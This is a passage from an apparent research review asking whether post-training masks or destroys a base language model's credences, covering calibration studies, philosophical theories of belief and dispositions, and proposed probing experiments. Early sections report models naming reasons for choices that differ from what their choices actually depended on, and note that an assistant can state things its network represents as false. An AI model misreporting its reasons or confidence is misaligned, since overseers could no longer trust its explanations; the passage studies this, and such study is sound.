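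The researchers fitted a logistic regression to 400 such problems per theme, which gave each attribute a weight and let them calculate how much it contributed to a choice. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. If drug A is one level better on efficacy, drug B is two levels better on safety, and they are otherwise equal, efficacy contributes 1.5 in favour of A and safety contributes 2 in favour of B. The regression predicts that the model will choose B, mainly because of safety.

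On new problems, the regression predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. The attribute the model named matched the regression's main one only 61.0% of the time. Usually only one or two of the four attributes favour the chosen option, so a model that named one of those at random would match about half the time if the ratings were drawn evenly. Some mismatches were also near-ties between the two largest contributions. When the researchers used the model's actual choice to identify the main attribute, the mismatch rate was 42.0% in the quarter of cases where those contributions were closest and 11.0% in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

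The researchers then tested 314 cases in which the regression and the model identified different attributes. Removing the regression's attribute changed the model's choice in 59.2% of them, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36.0%. The regression therefore identified what the choice depended on more reliably than the model did, even though it used no data from inside the network.

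Freedman and Toni studied priorities rather than confidence, and tested only post-trained models. Their result is still a reason not to assume that a model acts on the confidence it states. It is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding that numerical answers predict decisions well, since a model may report a probability accurately and still misreport why it made a choice.

### Confidence after a user replies

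If several measures all reflect one credence, they should change together when that credence changes. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested this in short conversations. A model answered a factual question, and the user then asked again, agreed, or rejected the answer and offered another one, either right or wrong. Before and after the user's reply, Tran recorded the model's stated confidence, P(True), the likelihood of the answer's tokens, and the output of a correctness probe trained on first answers and then left unchanged.

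The table gives the average change in each measure for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 trivia questions. Its accuracy was 59.5% before the user's reply.

| User's reply | Accuracy afterwards | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 57.0% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | 56.5% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Offers a wrong answer | 44.5% | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
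| Offers the right answer | 84.5% | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Stated confidence fell even when the user supplied the right answer and accuracy rose by 25 percentage points. When the user offered a wrong answer, the expected calibration error of stated confidence fell from 0.497 to 0.375, while that of likelihood rose from 0.230 to 0.411, so judging either measure by the other would be misleading.

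Tran argues correctly that measures which respond differently to the same replies can't all estimate one underlying confidence, but one of them still could. Likelihood probably rises because an answer that already appears in the conversation is easier to predict, whether or not it is true. The probe was trained on first answers and may not work as well on hidden states from later in a conversation. P(True) behaved more like a credence. It hardly moved when the user only asked again or agreed, and it fell by 0.85 on answers that changed from right to wrong. Its AUROC was 0.852 before the user offered a wrong answer and 0.862 afterwards.

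The probe's output may not be the number the model acts on. When the user asked again and a wrong answer stayed wrong, the output rose by 0.38 on average, or by 0.32 on questions the probe had not been trained on. But when Tran gave the model the option to abstain, it abstained on 94% of those questions, compared with 62% of the questions it had answered correctly both times. The probe's output may still have been lower for wrong answers than for right ones, so the model could have been using something related to it. But a rise in the output did not mean that the model was more willing to stand by its answer.

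The exact pattern in the table is specific to Qwen2.5-7B. In four other models the measures also diverged, but not in the same way, and the probe's rise on persistent errors generally did not replicate on new questions. Most of the analysis was exploratory, and the two hypotheses Tran preregistered for a pilot study failed. Tran did not change any hidden states or test any base models.

Tran's *Not One Belief* conflicts with Smolin and Wilder less than its title suggests. Smolin and Wilder found a single belief mainly in highly capable models that reasoned before answering, and they compared answers to the same case. Tran studied mostly small models that answered briefly, with users who kept changing the conversation.

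### Whose credences?

Together, the four studies suggest that some post-trained models have something like credences, which affect when they abstain and which bets they accept. The studies don't show that these are the base model's credences, because none of them compares a post-trained model with its base version.

A model could pass every test in this section even if post-training had replaced the base model's credences. Suppose the base model gave York 60% and Glasgow 30%, and post-training changed this to 20% for York and 75% for Glasgow. The new model would answer Glasgow, accept bets on Glasgow at suitable odds, and abstain less readily than if its confidence were 40%. A model could also pass if the base model's credences had survived. Abstaining on request is largely a learned behaviour, and post-training could have taught the model to base it on a credence it already had.

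Two earlier experiments come closer to showing that a post-trained model uses credences it inherited from its base model. Du and colleagues' truth direction and Miao and Ungar's confidence direction each came from a base model and still changed the replies of its post-trained version. But neither experiment tested whether the post-trained model responds to the base model's credences in particular uncertain answers.

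## On which accounts of credence do the base model's credences survive?

The working definition treats the probability a base model gives an answer as its credence in that answer. If that probability is not a degree of belief, post-training had no credence to mask or destroy, even if an engineer can recover the probability. Philosophers disagree about what a credence is, so a post-trained network may have kept the base model's credences on one account and lost them on another.

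### Was there a credence to lose?

Keeling and Street conclude that researchers who write that a model is 80% confident usually mean it literally, so the claims are false if language models have no credences. Keeling and Street note that researchers attribute confidence in propositions that are not about which token comes next, such as that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, so they are not just reporting token probabilities. Many researchers also say they want honest models, and some warn that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. That warning makes sense only if the model has a confidence of its own that its words can misreport, which suggests that these researchers mean more than that they can get well-calibrated numbers out of the model. Claims about calibration alone, such as Tan and colleagues' claim that a linear map recovers calibration information,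 do not depend on models having credences.

One argument for credences is that they would explain what models can do. For example, a model can move around a simulated environment using text commands and then describe its layout, perhaps because it has degrees of confidence about where things are. Keeling and Street think this explanation is possible but not established, since patterns in language might be enough for the task. They are equally cautious about probes that separate true statements from false ones. Such a probe would also succeed if the hidden states contained desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth. Even a belief-like state might only mark statements as true or false, with no degrees in between. Du and colleagues' truth direction, which put easy statements on the correct side, could be a state without degrees.

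Hofweber and colleagues doubt that a base model's internal states are beliefs. They hold that a belief is defective if it is false, which is not true of every state that represents the world. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. Training selects a base model's internal states for predicting text, so by this standard they are not beliefs, since a false state that improved prediction would not be defective. Post-training can reward truthful answers, and so can make truth a standard for these states. If this is right, the base model had no credences to lose, and any credences the post-trained model has first arose in post-training.

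*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) warns against inferring how a system works from what it was trained to do. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans track the truth about many things because it helps them survive. A base model could likewise track truth because it helps predict text. Hofweber and colleagues could accept this, since they ask what a state is for, not whether it is accurate. But their view has the odd consequence that a hidden state could become a belief without changing, if post-training merely started to reward the true answers it leads to. The state would carry the same information and have the same effects as before. Anyone who finds that hard to accept has a reason to define belief by what a state does, and on that definition base models may well have credences.

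### Which temperature shows the credence?

Even if a network has credences, its output probabilities depend on a temperature that the user can change. Take a post-trained model that gives York 97% and Glasgow 3% at T = 1. With the same weights, it gives York 85% at T = 2 and 80% at T = 2.5. Keeling and Street argue that a credence should depend only on the network, so a temperature chosen by the user distorts it. The most obvious exception is the temperature used in training, normally T = 1, because training adjusted the weights to correct the predictions the network made at that temperature.

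If T = 1 is also privileged in a post-trained model, the model's credence in York is 97%. An engineer who divides the logits by 2.5, as Kadavath and colleagues did, gets a useful forecast of 80%, but that forecast is not the model's credence, even if the base model gave York exactly 80%. By the working definition, the base model's credence is masked, because a fixed rule recovers it. On this view, though, the rule recovers the value of a credence the network no longer has.

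The argument for T = 1 is weaker after post-training because it relied on training that corrects predictions, and rewards for preferred answers don't do that. But calibration doesn't make T = 2.5 a better choice, since the fitted value depends on the engineer's questions and answer key, which aren't part of the network. A suitable reason for choosing a temperature would have to come from the network itself, and Kumaran and colleagues' results on abstention don't clearly provide one.

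### Credence as the chance of answering yes

Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence directly from its token probabilities. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent, such as "yes", "sure" and "indeed". If this total is a and the total for replies that dissent is d, the credence in p is

a/(a + d).

Suppose the model assents with probability 60%, dissents with probability 15%, and avoids the question with probability 25%. The credence is 60/75, or 80%. If post-training makes the model avoid the question more often, so that assent falls to 24% and dissent to 6%, the credence is still 80%. But if post-training moves probability from dissent to assent, making them 2% and 73%, the credence rises to 97%.

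Hofweber and colleagues define a credence as this ratio, so a change of the last kind cannot mask a credence. Once the ratio has changed, the old credence is gone, whatever a probe might find. This is hard to square with Christiano's argument that a model trained to give the best reply says "yes" to anything more likely than not. The definition would count such a model as nearly certain of every claim it says "yes" to. Hofweber and colleagues do say that they are defining only "revealed belief", and that the definition fails for models that have learned to answer against their beliefs. The model Christiano describes is not answering against its beliefs, but its replies can also fail to reflect how confident it is.

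Keeling and Street reject a nearly identical definition because it ignores hedges. Suppose a post-trained model answers "probably" 70% of the time, "yes" 28% and "no" 2%. Hofweber and colleagues would leave out "probably", because they treat such words as comments on the model's own confidence, so the credence would be 28/30, or 93%. Keeling and Street reply that "probably" expresses an attitude to the proposition just as "yes" does, but they see no obvious way to combine the two into one number. They also object that a model can give different probabilities for "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", so the credence depends on an arbitrary choice of wording. Post-training can worsen both problems by teaching a model to hedge and by making it more sensitive to wording, as it apparently did to Cox and colleagues' chat model.

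### A state that does a job

According to Keeling and Street, researchers who attribute credences to models mean a real internal state that, together with how much the agent values different outcomes, causes its behaviour. Neurons in a person and computations in a network could both realise such a state, as long as it played the same causal role in each.

On this account, the base model's credence survives if the post-trained network has a state that still represents the same answer to the same degree and still plays that role. A credence could meet this condition even if post-training has sharpened the model's output. Masking as defined here is not enough for the credence to survive, because it includes cases where a trace of the credence is perfectly readable but affects nothing.

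Whether the base model's state still does its job depends largely on how finely one describes that job. Sharpening ended the job if it was to make the network write "York" 60% of the time, but the job may continue if it was to make the network favour York over Glasgow to a certain degree. Similarly, a racing journalist who stops publishing odds and names only a favourite need not have changed her opinion of any horse. The broader description fits how people talk about belief, but it still requires evidence that the degree matters somewhere in the post-trained network, for example in whether the model abstains. If only the order of the answers mattered, a state that ranked York above Glasgow would do just as well as a credence of 60%.

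The account also needs a theory of what makes a state represent York. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy key conditions from several such theories. On informational theories, a state's content depends on what the state correlates with, so a hidden state can keep its content through post-training if the correlation persists. On teleosemantic theories, content depends on the state's function, so a new training objective might change the content even if the state stays the same, much as Hofweber and colleagues think a new objective can turn a state into a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein treat dispositions to act as a separate question from representation, and post-training could change a model's dispositions without changing its representations.

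### Whatever makes best sense of the choices

Another tradition defines an agent's credences by its choices, without reference to its internal states. Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences between acts satisfy certain rules, such as transitivity, the agent chooses as if maximising expected utility with one set of credences. Suppose a post-trained model almost always answers "York", but prefers a 65% chance of a prize to a bet that wins the same prize if York is right. Suppose it also prefers that bet to a 55% chance of the prize. On this account, its credence in York is between 55% and 65%, whatever probability it gives the word "York".

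If a model's credences are defined by the choices it would make, post-training can hide a credence from one kind of output but not from all of those choices. If the base and post-trained models both have a credence of 60% about York, they agree, even if post-training erased the base model's estimate and taught the network an equal one. A researcher who cares about the internal state would say the credence had been replaced, but by this definition it is the same credence. Smolin and Wilder's measurements suggest that some strong post-trained models have credences in this sense.

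It is less clear that a base model does. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that language models may not have preferences, and that the usual ways of eliciting a person's credences, such as bets or payments based on the Brier score, fail with a system that can't receive the money. These tests are especially unsuitable for a base model, because if it completes a description of a bet with "I accept", it may only be predicting what the person in the text would say. So a strict follower of Savage might find credences in the post-trained model and none in the base model. Hofweber and colleagues reach the same verdict for a different reason.

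The philosopher David Lewis, who regarded degrees of belief as real states that help to explain actions, thought that an interpreter should consider what a system's history would make it reasonable to believe, as well as its choices. He would attribute to a person the mistakes we would have made with the same evidence and training. This supports attributing to a base model a misconception that was common in its training text. Post-training may also matter apart from its effect on choices, because corrections from human raters change the history an interpreter should consider.

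### Four conditions

Herrmann and Levinstein combine parts of both traditions into four conditions for a belief-like representation, which a representation can satisfy to varying degrees. They recommend looking inside the network because a language model's behaviour is limited, while researchers can inspect and change all of its internal states.

Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition requires the representation to be right about settled facts that the model should know or, if it comes in degrees, to do well on a proper scoring rule. They include it because true beliefs should help to explain the model's success. A surviving base-model credence could meet this condition, but so could a more accurate replacement. Accuracy also proves little by itself. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein retested probes that classified over 80% of statements about common facts correctly. When they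 added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

To be coherent, a model must give the same answer for sentences that mean the same thing, and its degrees of belief must roughly obey the laws of probability. This can give us a reason to prefer one temperature over another. Suppose exactly one of the answers A, B and C is right, the base model's yes/no answers about them are coherent, and post-training then multiplies the log odds of every "yes" by 2.5.

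| Statement | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| A is right | 50% | 50% |
| B is right | 30% | 11% |
| C is right | 20% | 3% |
| A or B is right | 80% | 97% |

The base model's credences in A and B add up to its credence in "A or B". The post-trained model's add up to 61%, but its credence in "A or B" is 97%. Dividing the post-trained model's log odds by a temperature of T = 2.5 makes its credences add up correctly, and no other temperature does. One could therefore find T = 2.5 from the model's own answers, without an answer key, which is the kind of reason that Keeling and Street's argument requires.

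This works only if the base model was nearly coherent, and Hofweber and colleagues see no reason to expect that of a network trained on text full of contradictions. It would also fail for some post-trained models. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for probabilities in one particular way, their models gave an average of 79% to each of four competing options. No positive temperature can move a probability across 50%, so if a model gave all four options 79%, their total would stay above 200% at any such temperature.

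Uniformity requires one method of reading the representation to work across subjects, much as masking requires a single rule for all questions. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a practical requirement, because a representation that needed a new method for every subject would be of little use to researchers. They note some evidence that models don't meet it, since Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements could differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities. A credence that failed this condition would be hard to find but might still exist, and better methods might reveal a more complicated pattern that holds across subjects.

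Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion requires a model's output to depend on the representation. In one of their examples, a model generates advice to take an umbrella into the rain. A researcher then shifts its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now generates advice to take a newspaper instead, that is evidence that the original advice depended on the representation. A trace of the base model's credence that had no effect on the output would not meet this criterion.

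A post-trained model could meet all four conditions with credences quite unlike the base model's, because the conditions apply to one network at one time. Herrmann and Levinstein consider adding a condition about how beliefs should change, but they hesitate to require stability while training is still changing the weights. A post-trained model can therefore have credences on their account without having inherited them from the base model. To be inherited, the credences would also have to match the base model's on each question.

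### Packed glass and annealed glass

Philosophers also speak of masks when they discuss dispositions such as fragility. A simple theory holds that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a counterexample due to Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird, in which packing material stops a fragile glass from breaking. The packing masks the fragility without removing it. Lewis invented a different case, in which a sorcerer makes the glass tough the moment someone strikes it. Here the fragility is finkish, meaning that it disappears when tested.

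An ordinary change in a disposition is neither of these. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, mentions glass-blowers who anneal a new joint to make it less fragile. Afterwards, the joint does not retain its old fragility in a hidden form.

Suppose post-training changed only a network's output layer. The earlier layers would then be like the glass, and the new output layer like the packing. Everything that produced the base model's probabilities would remain except the old output layer, and restoring that layer would recover those probabilities exactly.

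Unlike the packing around the glass, though, the output layer is part of the network. Handfield and Bird (2007) argue in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* that if a permanent part of an object stops a disposition from showing, the object lacks that disposition. Joon, for example, can't digest lactose, but he avoids discomfort by mixing the enzyme lactase into his milky drinks. He is still lactose intolerant. Jim's body makes the same enzyme, and nobody would say that he has a masked intolerance.

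By this reasoning, the earlier layers keep their disposition, but the whole network loses its disposition to write "York" 60% of the time. A system prompt that tells the model to sound certain is more like the lactase in Joon's drink, because the user can remove it. The change in Llama 3.1 70B may also have been partly removable, since its P(True) scores returned close to the base model's when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the proposed answers into the user's message.

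Other philosophers would allow the whole network to keep its old disposition. Ashwell (2010) argues in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* that anyone who accepts masks and finks should accept ones inside the object. But some philosophers deny that even the packed glass is disposed to break when struck, and say it is only disposed to break when struck without the packing. On this view, a language model would be disposed to give the base model's probabilities when someone divides its logits by 2.5. That could be true, but it doesn't imply that the network already contains those probabilities as credences.

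Handfield and Bird also discuss a pocket calculator with a ten-digit display. One might say that its processor can add any two numbers and that only the display and memory limit it. They ask what justifies considering the processor alone, since the processor and memory together have a different disposition. The same question applies to the claim that a language model's credences are in its middle layers, especially because the working definition took the base model's credence from the whole network's output. One answer would be that those layers supply the same estimate to many kinds of behaviour, such as answering, abstaining and betting, while the output layer affects only how the estimate appears in words.

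Real post-training usually changes weights throughout the network, which looks more like annealing a glass than packing it. But a disposition can survive a change in weights. Two glasses can both be fragile with quite different internal structures, and two networks could assign York the same credence using different weights. Du and colleagues' results suggest that some of the base model's representations do carry over. If the new weights give the network a different estimate for York, though, the base model's credence has changed rather than been masked.

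LoRA, the method Zhu and colleagues used, is an unusual case because a developer can remove the weights it adds and get the original network back. But the added weights can alter the hidden states at many layers, so the base model's credence might not be readable from them while those weights are in place. The original network would then keep its disposition, as a packed glass stays fragile, but the adapted network would not count as masked in the sense used here, which requires its own outputs or hidden states to reveal the credence.

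A finkish credence would be present until someone asked for it. The weights don't change during a conversation, so the credence would have to disappear from the hidden states. A network might represent a 60% credence in York while processing the question, then replace it with 99% once the chat format marked the start of its reply. A probe at the end of the question would find the base model's credence, but a probe at the answer would not. If the output layer were only masking the credence, both probes would find it.

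### The network or the assistant?

A network can write in the voice of many characters, and post-training makes the helpful assistant the default. This raises the question of whose credences post-training destroys or masks.

On one view, credences belong to the network rather than to the characters it writes. The network can write a convincing essay by a student who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia while a hidden state represents that claim as false, so the mistake is the student's. This view also explains how an assistant can lie, since its words can conflict with what the network represents as true. It lets us directly compare a network's credences before and after post-training. However, the base model's output is an imperfect guide to its credences, because it reflects both what the network represents as true and what people tend to write.

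On the other view, only characters have beliefs, and the network produces them much as a games console runs the characters in a game. A base model's probability for an answer is then an average over possible speakers, and may be nobody's credence. Suppose a question makes the base model give 70% to a well-informed speaker, who would answer "Canberra" 95% of the time, and 30% to a careless one, who would do so 20% of the time. The overall probability of "Canberra" is

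0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 20% = 72.5%.

If post-training ensures that the well-informed speaker always answers, the probability rises from 72.5% to 95%, even though neither speaker has changed their mind. It may be impossible to recover the original 72.5% with a single rule, because the mixture of speakers can differ from question to question. That would be destruction under the working definition, but someone who attributes credences only to characters would say that no credence had been lost.

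However, choosing a better-informed speaker can't explain most overconfidence. Such a speaker should also be right more often, but Qwen2.5-7B became much more confident on MMLU without becoming more accurate. Choosing a speaker who merely sounds more confident would fit that result better.

The two views also imply different interpretations of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models assign more confidence to an answer when it appears as their own. If the credence belongs to the network, the prompt is distorting a measurement, but if it belongs to the assistant, the extra confidence could be a real feature of the character, as it is in a person who overrates their own answers. The assistant would then have at least one source of confidence that a base model answering a plain quiz question lacks, so a comparison of credences before and after post-training should use a base model that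 is continuing a transcript of the same assistant.

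## Which experiments would tell masking from destruction?

Whether a post-trained network still encodes its base model's probability for each question is a factual matter, however credence is defined. No published experiment settles it, but five kinds of test could help. Each needs a base model and a post-trained version with open weights. Researchers would fit a readout, such as Tan and colleagues' linear map, to the base model's probabilities on one set of questions. They would then apply it, unchanged and without an answer key, to the post-trained model's hidden states on new questions.

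The table gives the predictions. "Destroyed" here means that nothing has replaced the credence. An asterisk marks a design proposed here, which no cited study has run in this form.

| Test | Masked | Destroyed | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the base model gets confidently wrong* | The readout favours the base model's error | The readout favours no particular answer, or only a commonly tempting one | The readout favours the new model's answer, which is often the truth |
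| Agreement with the base model beyond correctness and difficulty* | Higher than with a similar base model | Close to zero with both | About equal with both |
| Control tasks and control networks* | The post-trained model's states beat every control | They do no better than the controls | They beat shuffled labels but not a similar network |
| Stronger and stronger post-training* | Agreement holds while overconfidence grows | Agreement falls, and so does discrimination | Agreement falls, but discrimination holds or improves |
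| Altering the recovered signal* | Behaviour changes if the network uses the credence | There is no signal to alter | Only altering the new credence changes behaviour |

### Questions the base model gets confidently wrong

If a well-calibrated base model gives 2,000 answers a credence of 85% each, about 300 of them will be wrong. On those 300, a readout can't match both the base model's credence and the truth. Suppose researchers apply two readouts, P and Q, to the post-trained model and record the credence that each gives the base model's answer.

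| | 1,700 right answers | 300 wrong answers | Average | Brier score | Average distance from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 85% | 85% | 85% | 0.128 | 0 |
| Readout P | 83% | 82% | 83% | 0.125 | 2 points |
| Readout Q | 95% | 10% | 82% | 0.004 | 20 points |

Readout P repeats the base model's errors at nearly their original strength, as we would expect if post-training only masked the base model's credences. An engineer would choose readout Q because it has a far better Brier score, but Q returns the truth where the base model was wrong, so its success is no evidence that those credences survived. The two readouts have almost the same average, so comparing averages would not reveal this difference.

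P might still be estimating difficulty. A readout that had learned only that models get 85% of such questions right would give 85% to whatever the post-trained model answered. When both models give the same wrong answer, this would look the same as a recovered credence, so the informative questions are the ones that post-training corrected. Suppose the base model gave B 85%, and the post-trained model now answers A, which is right. P would put 85% on A if it were estimating difficulty, and on B if it had recovered the base model's credence.

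A readout that returns B is weaker evidence of masking if B is an error that many models make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on MMLU. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors. So if a readout picks the base model's wrong option on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, it matches the base model no better than a typical unrelated model would.

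The baseline should also vary by question, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compare pairs from a group of 38 models. For each pair, they use the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question coincide. If 90% of the other models' wrong answers are B, two wrong answers coincide about 82% of the time, and a readout that returns B is weak evidence. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over three options, the rate is 33%, and a readout of B is stronger evidence.

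Extreme agreement can also point to a faulty answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions in MMLU-Pro on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. It reports that in six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was right. Researchers would need to check by hand the questions that models get confidently wrong. They should also select the questions with one wording and measure the base model's credence with another, or they will include errors caused only by the wording.

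A cleaner version, also proposed here, would use training to create the credences. Researchers could continue training a base model on documents about invented people. For one person, 60% of the documents might give York as the birthplace and 30% Glasgow, with other proportions for other people. The researchers would measure the resulting credences and then post-train the model on unrelated material. No other network would have been trained on these proportions, so a readout that recovered them for people excluded from its fitting would have to get them from this network. The weakness is that facts learned late from artificial documents may survive post-training better or worse than ordinary knowledge.

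Existing studies have not run the basic test. Xi and colleagues did not report the base model's probabilities for the errors their model made every time, and Tan and colleagues compared their map with the base model only on average. A failure on the test would also be hard to interpret, because a network could contain both its old credence and a new one, and Q might have found the new one.

### Agreement beyond correctness and difficulty

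Confidently wrong answers are a small and unusual sample, so a broader test would compare the readout with the base model on every question, controlling for whether the answer is right and how hard the question is. Averages would not be enough, because they can hide disagreement on individual questions. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence and answer probabilities moved together when averaged by task, model and prompt, but that their average correlation on individual questions was only 0.135.

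Difficulty can be measured by how often models answer a question correctly. Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each of theirs 20 times with the options in different orders, and used its accuracy as the score. A score from one model leaves out whatever makes a question hard for others, so the test also needs a second base model of equal accuracy for comparison. Call the readout R, the post-trained model's own base model B, and the comparison model C. The partial correlation between R and B, with C held fixed, is

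(r_RB − r_RC × r_BC) / √((1 − r_RC²)(1 − r_BC²)),

where r_RB is the ordinary correlation between R and B, and so on.

Suppose the readout (R) contains only a general estimate of difficulty. It correlates at 0.60 with each of the base models (B and C), which correlate at 0.65 with each other. The partial correlation between R and B, with C held fixed, is then 0.35, even though R contains nothing specific to B, because C is an imperfect measure of the difficulty that all three share. Researchers should therefore compare it with the partial correlation between R and C, with B held fixed, which is also 0.35. If R's correlation with B were 0.70, the two partial correlations would be 0.51 and 0.27, and that gap would favour masking.

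The choice of C matters a great deal, as a study of introspection shows. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) asked 21 open models which of two sentences was better English, then compared the replies with the probabilities the models gave each sentence. A model's replies predicted the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. Once the researchers controlled for similarity, a model's replies predicted its own probabilities no better than another model's. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) cautions that this conclusion rests on null results and cites other work in which models did show some self-knowledge.

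By the same reasoning, if B does better than a dissimilar C, that might be only because B and the post-trained model learned from the same text. The best comparison would be a base model trained in the same way from a different random seed. Song and colleagues used several such versions of Olmo 2, and Tan and colleagues used Olmo 2 checkpoints from three stages of post-training. Researchers may therefore be able to run this test without training a new language model.

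In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's hidden states or those of another model that had read the same question. Over all questions, a model's own states gave no consistent advantage. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe could do well by predicting the other model's success. On questions that only one of the two models got right, a model's own states did about 5% better on factual questions, but not on mathematics. All three models in the study were post-trained. A test for masking would instead train probes to predict the base model's probability, and the most informative questions would be those on which the two base models disagree.

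Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states from early in a model's reasoning barely improved on a difficulty measure at predicting success across questions, but still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. A credence that survives post-training should reproduce the base model's preference for York over Glasgow and the approximate strength of that preference.

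A test of credences needs to measure the distance between two models' probabilities, which some existing measures of similarity don't do. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) proposes one that suits the study of shared mistakes. It uses full answer probabilities and counts different mistakes as disagreements. It computes how often two models would agree if each sampled an answer, then adjusts for the agreement expected from their accuracy. Two identical, calibrated models that give 60% to one option and 40% to the other on every question would agree in 52% of samples, compared with an expected 50.1%, and would score 0.04 on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

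Even if the credences survived intact, agreement wouldn't be perfect, because the base model's own probabilities change with the wording. A realistic ceiling is the base model's agreement with itself across paraphrases. Researchers should also report results separately for questions on which the two versions choose the same answer, as Proskurina and colleagues did when they compared the vocabulary of the models' explanations. Agreement well below the ceiling but above the comparison model's would mean that the credences partly survived, though the test can't show whether the network uses what survived.

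### Control tasks and control networks

A readout with enough weights may learn its target itself instead of finding it in the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with probes that identify parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word a random label, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

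A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, while a small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, was 26.0 points for the probe and 4.5 for the network, so the network's success on the real task was weaker evidence about the hidden states. The same concern applies to Tan and colleagues' map, which has millions of weights.

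Their control needs a change before it can test credences. A probe can reuse a memorised random label when the same word recurs, but a random label memorised for one question doesn't help with a new one. A better control would shuffle the base model's probabilities among questions with the same topic and difficulty. A readout fitted to the shuffled values could learn only the average for each kind of question, so any advantage of the real readout would come from differences between questions of the same kind. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning, inserted into another run, will lead to the right answer. Success depends on the state's position in the chain, so the control shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The paper reports that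 the real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because the best model for a random-label task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task unlike real language, and proposes a different control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a method that scored 74% on random labels, although other evidence suggested that the method learned little by itself. The hidden states may already contain what a control task requires, such as the identity of each word. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to convey the labels given the hidden states, which penalises a probe that needs many examples.

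Control networks avoid some of these problems. Researchers would fit the same map to the same target, Llama's base probabilities, but start from other networks' hidden states. One control could be an untrained network with random weights. Its states still reflect which words the question contains, so it shows how much a map can learn from vocabulary. Another could be a post-trained model of similar accuracy from a different company. Suppose the map explains 70% of the variation in the base model's credences on new questions when it starts from Llama's post-trained version, 55% from the unrelated model and 10% from the untrained network. Then only the 15-point gap between Llama and the unrelated model is evidence of anything inherited from Llama's base model.

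The strictest control would be a model trained from a different random seed and given the same post-training. It never had this base model's credences, so it shows how well a map can do when they are certainly absent. The readout should also succeed on a network that certainly has them, such as the base model with its logits multiplied by 2.5. If a control network did as well as Llama's own post-trained version, that wouldn't prove destruction, because both networks might carry the same information.

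### Turning up the strength of post-training

If credences survive light post-training but disappear under heavy post-training, comparing a single pair of models can't show how much post-training it takes to destroy them. Tan and colleagues' map still gave low calibration error after all three stages of Olmo 2's post-training, but those stages differ in method as well as amount, and low calibration error doesn't show that a model's credences match the base model's on each question. A better experiment would start from one base model and vary one thing at a time. For example, researchers could reward correct answers, save a checkpoint every few hundred steps, and repeat the run with several values of β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. At each checkpoint they would measure overconfidence, discrimination and question-by-question agreement with the base model.

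The experiments should use two readouts of the model's credences, one fitted at the first checkpoint and then kept fixed, and the other refitted at each checkpoint. If both kept working, post-training would have left the credences in the same form. If only the refitted one worked, the network would still carry the information but in a changed form, which still counts as masking. If both failed at the same point, that would be evidence that the credences had been destroyed or replaced. Discrimination, the ability to tell good answers from bad ones, could then help separate those two cases, because a network with new credences should still have it.

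Recovery may fade gradually, as theory predicts when β approaches zero. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) distinguishes whether a rule exists for converting a model's word probabilities to a reference probability from whether that rule is stable. Suppose a model with credences of 50% and 90% outputs 99.0% and 99.2%. An exact rule could separate them, but if a slight rewording raised the first output by 0.2 points, the rule would return 90% instead of 50%. Researchers should therefore report how much error rewording causes in the recovered credence at each checkpoint.

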